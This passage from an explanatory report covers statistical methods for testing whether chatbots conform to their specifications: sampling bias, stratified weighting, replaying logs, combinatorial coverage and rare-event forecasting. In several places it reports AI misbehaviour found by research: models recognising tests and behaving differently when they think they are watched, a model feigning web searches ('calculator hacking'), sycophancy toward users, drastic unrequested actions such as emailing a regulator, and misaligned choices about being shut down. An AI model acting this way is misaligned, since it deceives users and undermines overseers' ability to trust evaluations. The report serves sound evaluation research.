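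Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and giving a recorded answer, so Trump's voters were slightly less likely than others to appear in the data. With that correlation, an estimate from the self-reported preferences of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

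### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely check a large survey against the truth. Covid-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because health authorities counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared those counts with three surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose:

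| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

Axios–Ipsos, the smallest survey, was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. It recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave internet access to people who lacked it, while Delphi–Facebook recruited active Facebook users. In April 2021, Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size was below 10.

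The official counts were also imperfect, but Bradley and colleagues found that a 5% error in them would still leave the Facebook survey at least 14 points too high. Its error also grew during the campaign, so the survey overstated both the level of vaccination and its increase. A biased sample of chatbot conversations could distort a trend in the same way.

*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post about the study, says that overcoming even a small bias is extremely difficult with a sample that is big but still far short of 99% of the population. It explains that people trust such samples because a 99% sample would be almost free of error, so they expect the estimate to improve steadily as the sample gets closer to that size.

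India had a similar pattern. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by 37 points on average, compared with 14 points for a survey with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that most surveys in Germany underestimated vaccination in the first months of the campaign and overestimated it later. A tester who measured the bias once and subtracted it from every later result could therefore make the estimate worse.

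### Sampling and weighting real traffic

The obvious remedy is to define the population and sample from it at random. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter (2023) urged the EU to make this the core of its conformity assessments for AI systems. They called for a precise definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and tests on independent random samples.

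Testers can sample conversations from an existing chatbot's logs, but privacy rules block access to some conversations, outside auditors usually can't see any, and a new product has no logs. A random sample also contains few hard prompts. In the chatbot example, a sample of 10,000 prompts would include only about 200 hard ones.

Stratified sampling solves this last problem. The tester divides the traffic into groups, samples each group separately, and weights the results by each group's share of traffic:

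$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

Here $W_h$ is the traffic share of group $h$ and $\hat p_h$ its measured conformance rate. These are three ways to divide 10,000 prompts in the example:

| Everyday prompts | Hard prompts | Standard error, all traffic | Standard error, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 | 200 | 0.10 points | 3.2 points |
| 8,830 | 1,170 | 0.08 points | 1.3 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.10 points | 0.6 points |

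The first row is roughly what a simple random sample gives. The second row is the best division for estimating the overall rate, and it does as well with 5,700 prompts as a simple random sample does with 10,000. If the tester applies the weights at the end, the half-and-half test from the start of this section estimates the overall rate about as well as a simple random sample and the rate on hard prompts much better.

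Those weights must be right. If hard prompts make up 4% of traffic rather than 2%, the true violation rate is 1.7%, not 1.1%, and the error from the wrong weights is about six times the standard error. Estimating the weights requires classifying a random sample of real prompts, and doing so again as usage changes.

Testers can also reweight a test that didn't sample from traffic, but they must make the stronger assumption that its hard prompts are about as hard as the hard prompts users send. Prompts that a team wrote to cause trouble may be harder. Reweighting can fail when this kind of assumption is wrong. The Census vaccine survey weighted its responses by age, sex, race and education and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May, apparently because the people who answered differed from those in the same groups who didn't.

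### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Logs record how the old model behaved, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real conversations to predict how a new model would behave before its release. They picked user turns at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they used the same grader to measure the rates in the new model's real traffic and check their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

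The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, meaning cases where the rate of a type of prohibited content in traffic rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, for which they never produced a failure from any of the models.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts of the rates themselves after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. On average, these forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. That assumption was hard to improve on because many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer than that assumption in 8.

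The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, such as in how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but still too imprecise to check a target such as "at most 2% violations" when the true rate is near 2%.

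Replays also have the same gaps as the logs. OpenAI's sample left out users who don't let the company use their data to improve models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the developer interface and the Codex coding tool. People may well choose temporary chats for the topics where a chatbot is most likely to go wrong. The check after release can't reveal such a bias, because it left out the same conversations. It can't reveal the grader's mistakes either, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome.

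Usage also changes over time. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but a conformance rate measured from traffic should at least be reported with the dates of that traffic.

Outside auditors can try the same method on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The rates were typically within a factor of three of those in ChatGPT traffic, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. This is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were old and most had no more than two user messages. The method was much less accurate for misbehaviour involving tools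 and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

### Why testers still use hard prompts

Testers can find faults with fewer prompts if the prompts are hard. In the chatbot example, a tester needs 9 hard prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, but 274 prompts from ordinary traffic. A developer who wants to repair the chatbot will therefore learn much more per prompt from the hard ones. Although hard prompts are 2% of traffic, they cause 55% of the violations that users encounter, so fixing the faults they reveal also lowers the overall violation rate.

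The same reasoning applies to choosing which logs to read. OpenAI has used model judges to select real conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and reports that these are roughly twice as likely as others to contain problems. Reviewers can so find the same number of problems by reading about half as many conversations, but treating the selection as a random sample would about double the estimated problem rate.

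Hard prompts can also expose faults in the specification. The stress test by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues revealed thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. A random sample of everyday requests of the same size would probably have revealed far fewer, because such requests rarely force a choice between competing values.

Some evidence suggests that tests with hard prompts can rank models correctly even though they exaggerate violation rates. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for any misaligned behaviour in 11 models' answers to WildChat prompts, and compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's adversarial auditing agent. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Both may be measuring a general quality that better models have more of. Or common failures such as made-up facts may dominate Petri's overall score, in which case the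 agreement would be weak evidence about the rarer and more serious behaviour that Petri was built to find.

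## Situations the test leaves out

Testers can reweight everyday and hard prompts to match real traffic, but only if they have sampled both. If people use a chatbot in 12 languages and the testers wrote every prompt in English, reweighting can't show how the chatbot behaves in the other 11.

Let $w$ be the share of use that the test covers, meaning the situations from which the testers could have drawn a prompt, and let $p$ be the conformance rate there. The rest of use has an unknown conformance rate $q$, so the overall rate is

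$$P = wp + (1-w)q$$

Since $q$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$wp \;\le\; P \;\le\; wp + (1-w)$$

Suppose a chatbot conforms 99.9% of the time in situations that make up 60% of use. The lower limit on its overall conformance rate is $0.6 \times 0.999 = 59.9\%$, and the upper limit is 99.9%. The 40-point gap depends only on $w$, so testing more prompts from the same situations wouldn't narrow it.

Hardly anyone would expect $q$ to be zero, but the formula also shows what a reader has to assume. For the overall rate to reach 95%, $q$ must be at least

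$$\frac{0.95 - 0.5994}{0.4} \approx 87.7\%$$

That may well be plausible. For the overall rate to be 99%, $q$ must be at least 97.65%, so violations can be up to 23.5 times as common in the untested situations as in the tested ones.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

At least six things can change whether an answer conforms to the specification: the clause, the user's language, the length of the conversation, the system prompt, the available tools and the access mode (the consumer app or the developer interface). Klem and Peters cite earlier studies in which sycophancy differed between Arabic and English, and even between prompts using "I believe" and "they believe".

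If a test leaves out 10% of use on each of the six dimensions, and the omissions are independent, it covers only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of use. If the omissions never overlap, it covers 40%. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, calculates coverage separately for dimensions such as tools and models, then takes the geometric mean. This score usefully falls to zero if the testers forgot a dimension entirely. But 90% coverage on every dimension gives a score of 90%, so the score does not estimate $w$.

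Testing every combination is infeasible. Crossing the 225 clauses in OpenAI's suite with 20 languages, 4 conversation lengths, 10 system prompts, 5 sets of tools and 2 access modes gives 1.8 million combinations. Supporting a 95% conformance rate would take at least 59 prompts per combination, or about 106 million in total.

### Testing pairs instead of everything

Software engineers have the same problem with settings that users can combine freely. A common solution is pairwise testing, which includes every pair of values at least once but not every full combination. For three dimensions with two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

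| Test | Language | Conversation | Access mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Short | Consumer app |
| 2 | English | Long | Developer interface |
| 3 | Arabic | Short | Developer interface |
| 4 | Arabic | Long | Consumer app |

If the chatbot always fails in long Arabic conversations, test 4 reveals it. If it fails only in long Arabic conversations through the developer interface, all four tests miss it. Catching that failure requires three-way testing, which includes every combination of three values.

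The savings are much larger for bigger problems. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe a smartphone app that has to work under 172,800 combinations of settings. Pairwise testing takes 29 tests, three-way testing 137, four-way testing 625 and six-way testing 9,168.

Data on past failures supports testing so few combinations. In one NASA database application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, and combinations of at most two values triggered 93%. In the systems that Kuhn and colleagues describe, no failure required a combination of more than six values. They still warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls combinatorial testing "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing" if no failure involves more factors than the tests combine.

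The method also assumes that the testers have listed the right factors and values, and that a faulty combination fails every time. The last assumption doesn't hold for chatbots. If a combination causes a violation 5% of the time, testers need 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. In the example with 1.8 million combinations, pairwise testing needs 4,500 combinations, because each of the 225 clauses has to appear with each of the 20 languages. At 59 answers per combination, testers need 265,500 answers, about 445 times the size of OpenAI's suite.

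AI models may also depend on more complicated combinations than ordinary software does. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied four models that answer questions about images. They altered the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typos, each at four strengths. They tested all 40 single changes and all 400 pairs of one image change and one question change.

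Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, correctly answered 540 and 658 questions respectively, both in their original form and under each change applied alone. But 28.7% and 25.8% of these questions went wrong under at least one combination of changes. For one question, Qwen2.5-VL gave the right answer, "Black", when the image was slightly blurry or the text had a few garbled letters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were applied. Testing pairwise sets of 25 combinations found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, while testing 25 combinations that had often caused failures in other models found about 80%.

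These are small models. Fewer than 0.6% of their answers to the combined changes were wrong, so a user who sends one blurry photo with one typo is unlikely to get a wrong answer. The 26% to 29% figure matters to anyone certifying that a request is safe under all the conditions in the library.

### Microsoft's coverage study

Automated test generators can cover more situations than people have time to write tests for. ASSERT, Microsoft's tool for turning written requirements into tests, expands a specification into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which developers can edit. It then generates test cases across conditions they choose, such as the type of task or the available tools.

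Microsoft compared ASSERT with a more direct way of generating tests from the same written intent. The study tested three target models on five behaviours (social scoring, sycophancy, task adherence, tool-use governance and unsafe health guidance). ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour space, found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting, and had about half as many cases on which every model behaved the same way.

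Microsoft built the tool, supplied the baseline and ran the comparison, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The ratio of 1.2 is also hard to interpret without the underlying shares, because it could mean an increase from 50% to 60%, which would leave large gaps, or from 80% to 96%. The score measures the share of the intended behaviour space that the test covers, not the share of actual use, so leaving out a situation doesn't lower the score if nobody thought of it when defining that space.

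Microsoft says that vague specifications produce vague scenarios and that synthetic conversations can miss failures that appear only in production. It advises against treating such a test as a compliance certification.

### The same model through a different door

Most researchers test models through the developer interface because it is cheaper and easier to control, but most of the public uses an app. Klem and Peters measured how much this difference affects sycophancy in ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster. A GPT-4o judge decided whether each answer validated the user, softened criticism or accepted the user's framing.

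For another 1,000 conflicts, they presented each side's version separately and recorded how often a chatbot told both parties that they were in the right. These are the differences between the app and the developer interface, in percentage points. A positive number means more sycophancy in the app:

| | Validation | Softened criticism | Accepted framing | Sided with both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
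| ChatGPT | +0.2 | +17.5 | +29.9 | +24.2 |
| Claude | +11.2 | +31.2 | +15.0 | +16.2 |
| Gemini | +14.9 | +21.2 | −4.5 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek | +1.1 | +5.6 | +1.1 | −39.3 |

All but the three smallest differences were statistically significant. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 62.8% of the time through the developer interface, compared with 92.7% in the app, so a tester who used only the developer interface would have underestimated how often app users encounter this behaviour. DeepSeek sided with both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the developer interface, almost twice the 43.0% in the app.

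The first three columns depend on a rather poor judge, GPT-4o. Among answers on which two human annotators agreed, GPT-4o labelled 52% as accepting the framing, while the humans labelled 30% that way. The last column is more reliable because the chatbots had to answer with a fixed label, so no judge was needed. The study can't show what causes the differences. Apps may add system prompts, safety filters or memory, or route requests differently. They also change often, so the figures describe the products as they were in April and May 2026.

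### When a model recognises the test

Suppose a model conforms at rate $p_T$ when it takes a prompt for a test and at rate $p_U$ when it takes it for real use. If it takes a share $a$ of test prompts and a share $b$ of real prompts for tests, and the prompts are otherwise alike, the measured rate exceeds the real one by

$$(a-b)(p_T - p_U)$$

The figures from Williams and colleagues for GPT-5.2 are an $a$ of at least 98.9% and a $b$ of 5.4%. If such a model conformed 99% of the time when it believed it was being tested and 95% of the time otherwise, the measured rate would be about 99.0% and the rate in real use 95.2%. In effect, the test leaves out the situation in which the model believes its user is real, which is nearly all of its use.

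Other models can also tell tests from real conversations, though less reliably. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

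A model that recognises a test may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Value Leakage* (2026), almost every model's own values influenced its answers much less when it was told that the prompt was a test. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding remarks about being tested to models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers.

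Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The models may simply have become more careful whenever a prompt emphasised that the answer mattered.

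According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Making tests more realistic

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make Petri's audits harder to recognise as tests. In their "critique refinement" method, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the model under test generates a critique of what makes them look like a test. The auditor then revises the drafts, and the copy selects the most realistic one.

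To measure realism, they showed the model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time:

| Model | Ordinary audit chosen | Refined audit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The improvement is real, but the models still identified most of the audits. For coding tasks, the researchers also ran the models inside real coding products such as Claude Code. This raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but for GPT-5.5 only from 0.1% to 3%. (Anthropic, whose models were among those tested, provided most of the computing power and employs one of the authors.)

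Models also behaved differently in more realistic audits. Ordinary audits often made the harmful request openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. It went along more often when the auditor placed the same kind of harm inside routine work. GPT-5.5's overall score for concerning behaviour improved in the realistic audits, partly because they no longer created the dramatic situations in which the model had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. An unrealistic test can therefore understate concerning behaviour in one model and overstate it in another.

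Replaying real conversations works better where logs exist. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool calls, the simulated sessions passed for the real ones in 49.5% of paired comparisons, up from 11.6% without these aids.

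### What to disclose, and when to extrapolate

A conformance report should name the languages, conversation lengths, system prompts, tools and access modes the test covered, and estimate what share of use they represent. Developers can estimate that share from their logs. Outside testers often can't, but they can still list what they left out. Williams and colleagues, for example, list the kinds of traffic they excluded from their forecasts for ChatGPT and say that their estimates best represent the remainder.

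Reports should also say how often the model seemed to recognise the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in deployment, except in the jailbreak evaluation, where testers try to get around a model's safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Extrapolating to an untested situation is reasonable if the system is the same and the missing factor has made little difference wherever testers have varied it. Testers can check their extrapolations by leaving out a situation they have tested and predicting its result from the others. In the sycophancy study, DeepSeek and the other three chatbots all softened criticism more in the app, so predicting the direction for DeepSeek from the other three would have been correct. The same method would have been badly wrong about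 how often DeepSeek sided with both parties, which the other three did 10 to 24 points more often in the app and DeepSeek did 39 points less often.

A small random sample from the missing situations is usually better than an argument about them. Take the chatbot that conforms 99.9% of the time on 60% of use. If testers draw 59 prompts at random from the other 40% and every answer conforms, they can be 95% confident that $q$ is above 95%. The lower limit on the overall rate then rises from 59.9% to

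$$0.6 \times 0.999 + 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 97.9\%$$

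## Violations too rare to appear in a test

If a chatbot violates a clause once per million answers and gives a billion answers a day, it commits about a thousand violations a day. A test on 3,000 random prompts would produce no violations 99.7% of the time. Under the zero-failure plan, that result would support the claim that the violation rate is below 0.1%, which still allows up to a million violations a day.

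Much larger tests can also miss rare violations. When Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, they estimated that they could detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of answers, or 30,000 per billion. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### The same problem in aircraft software

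Aviation engineers faced this difficulty decades ago, because critical systems on civil aircraft may cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what failure-free testing can show. If software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the testers knew nothing about its failure rate beforehand, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

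$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A system therefore needs a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failure. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has given 3,000 answers with no violations has an even chance of at least one violation in the next 3,000. At a billion answers a day, it gives 3,000 answers in about a quarter of a second.

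A developer's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If its last eight products all met the requirement, and the testers again start by treating every success rate as equally likely, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is only $(8+1)/(8+2) = 90\%$.

Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. They allow one exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years.

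Chatbots are closer to this exception than to flight control. Testers can collect answers in parallel, and 3 million conforming answers would support a rate below one violation per million. At 5 cents an answer, that costs \$150,000. But a judge with a false-alarm rate of 2% would wrongly flag 60,000 of those answers, and people would have to check them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe a similar shift in software testing. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt became whether testers could trust the test equipment and the mechanism that decides which outputs are correct. They also reject the idea of a single numerical limit for all systems.

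### Elicitation probabilities

A single conforming answer gives little information about how likely a violation was. Suppose one prompt produces a violation once in a hundred answers and another once in a billion. The system will almost certainly pass a single trial of either prompt, although a violation is ten million times as likely with the first.

The elicitation probability is the chance that an answer to one fixed prompt shows a given behaviour. If testers can estimate it for violations, they can tell whether some prompts are much more likely than others to cause one, even among prompts that have passed every test.

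The obvious way to estimate how often a prompt produces a violation is to send it many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 harmful requests and five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always picked its most likely next word, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness.

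Testers with access to the model's word probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful sentence is, instead of sampling answers until it appears. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. One calculation is enough, even if the result is one in a trillion. However, a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and each calculation covers only one wording.

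The wording of a request can also greatly change the probability of a violation. Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the riskiest of 25 paraphrases raised Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to one in 700. The probability that one prompt elicits a violation is therefore a poor guide to compliance with a whole clause, and testers need the distribution of these probabilities across many prompts.

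### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment. They first estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each test prompt and convert it into a score:

$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$$

A higher score means a riskier prompt. The conversion spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all be crowded near zero.

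The next step is to take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of $S$, the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, gives some reason to expect a straight line in this region:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ deployment prompts, they set $S = 1/n$, solve for the score, and convert it back into a probability:

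$$\psi = -\frac{\log n + b}{a} \qquad\qquad p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and the ten highest scores happen to lie exactly on a line. The tenth riskiest prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest has one in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a factor of 1.5 over a tenfold range of rarity, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor over each further tenfold range:

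| Rarity of the prompt | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

With only ten points, one prompt can greatly change the forecast. If the riskiest of the ten prompts had an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000 and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would rise from 1.7% to about 14%.

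Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the table, one prompt in 100,000 exceeds 1.7%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one violation when the system answers each of the $n$ prompts once:

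$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The aggregate risk can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a violation, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiment used requests for dangerous information on 19 topics. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each topic, and the researchers calculated how likely each of four models was to give one particular harmful reply. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

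The forecast worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low in 34% of cases. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten as the researchers' method does, was too low in 72% of cases. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

| Forecast quantity | Average error of the line, in orders of magnitude | Average error of the log-normal baseline |
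|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method usually works fairly well, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

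A second experiment tested behaviour closer to what everyday clauses cover. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to go ahead with changes that would temporarily shut it down. They forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice that any system prompt would produce. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. A developer most needs a forecast when no test prompt has yet made the misaligned choice more likely than not. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

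These deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion answers means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but could not check because doing so would require billions of prompts.

### When the test misses a kind of prompt

The forecast assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This is often false, for example when a team writes the test prompts. Even with a random sample, the forecast can be wrong. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an especially effective family of tricks. A test of 1,000 prompts contains none of them 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. When the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low.

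Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, also found underestimates on real prompts. They took WildChat conversations whose prompts were marked "toxic" and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest such probability was too low for all eleven models. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment was only eight times as large as the test.

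The straight line is also an assumption. The forecast is too low if the scores of the riskiest prompts rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the usual way of assigning ranks to the top ten scores tends to raise forecasts, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated the risk about twice as often as they underestimated it.

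To reduce the forecast error, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its riskiest answers fall closer to the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, it cut the error by a factor of about three. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, for instance if the model moves a forbidden statement to later in its reply. Anyone who uses this method should therefore check the model with other measurements.

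Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but their forecasting task was much easier. They used 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict results for the other 70%, so the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test.

### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

Another approach is to look for violations where they are common and then correct for having looked there. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in real use, $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $p_x$ its elicitation probability. The violation rate is

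$$v = E_{x\sim D}[p_x] = E_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,p_x\right]$$

Suppose all violations come from one kind of prompt, which makes up one in 10,000 real prompts and causes a violation 1% of the time. The true violation rate is then one in a million. If testers draw 10,000 prompts and make half of them this kind, they will see about 50 violations. They weight each violation by this kind's share of real prompts divided by its share of test prompts, $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimated rate is $50 \times 0.0002/10{,}000$, or one in a million. If they sampled prompts at their real frequency instead, they would need about 50 million to see as many violations.

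As with stratified sampling, the weights must be right, and the estimate misses violations on any dangerous kind of prompt that the test never includes.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each event was a particular word becoming the top choice of a very small language model. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on about 4 billion random inputs. Each method then estimated the probability from only 65,536 runs.

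Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any input that causes the event. One version records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each state into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. A few tens of thousands of states yield billions of combinations, some of which may produce the rare word. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because a search can fail when triggering inputs are very hard to find.

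Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied that problem on the same kind of small model. For the rarest events, a search often finds no trigger, so the estimate is zero. They also show that the best method depends on which kind of error is worse. A method that tends to overestimate can be better if missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

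In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a later study of more capable models, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million random samples. They used variations of school mathematics problems and found that errors were highly concentrated. On one problem, 82% of the mistakes by the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. By learning to sample such cases more often, they cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. Conformance tests are harder, because a program can check the answers to mathematics problems, and the researchers knew exactly how often each variation occurred.

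Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to answers instead of prompts. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors can't use it on commercial systems.

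Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of excessively long answers using only a model's prompts and answers. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. Their method finds the prompts with the longest answers, generates variations of them, keeps those with the longest answers, and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the top 10%, the final group represents $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000, of the original distribution. Estimating a probability took as few as 200 answers, but the prompts are strings of words generated from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, because verdicts of only "conforms" or "violates" can't guide the search until it has found a violation.

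### Which clauses need these methods

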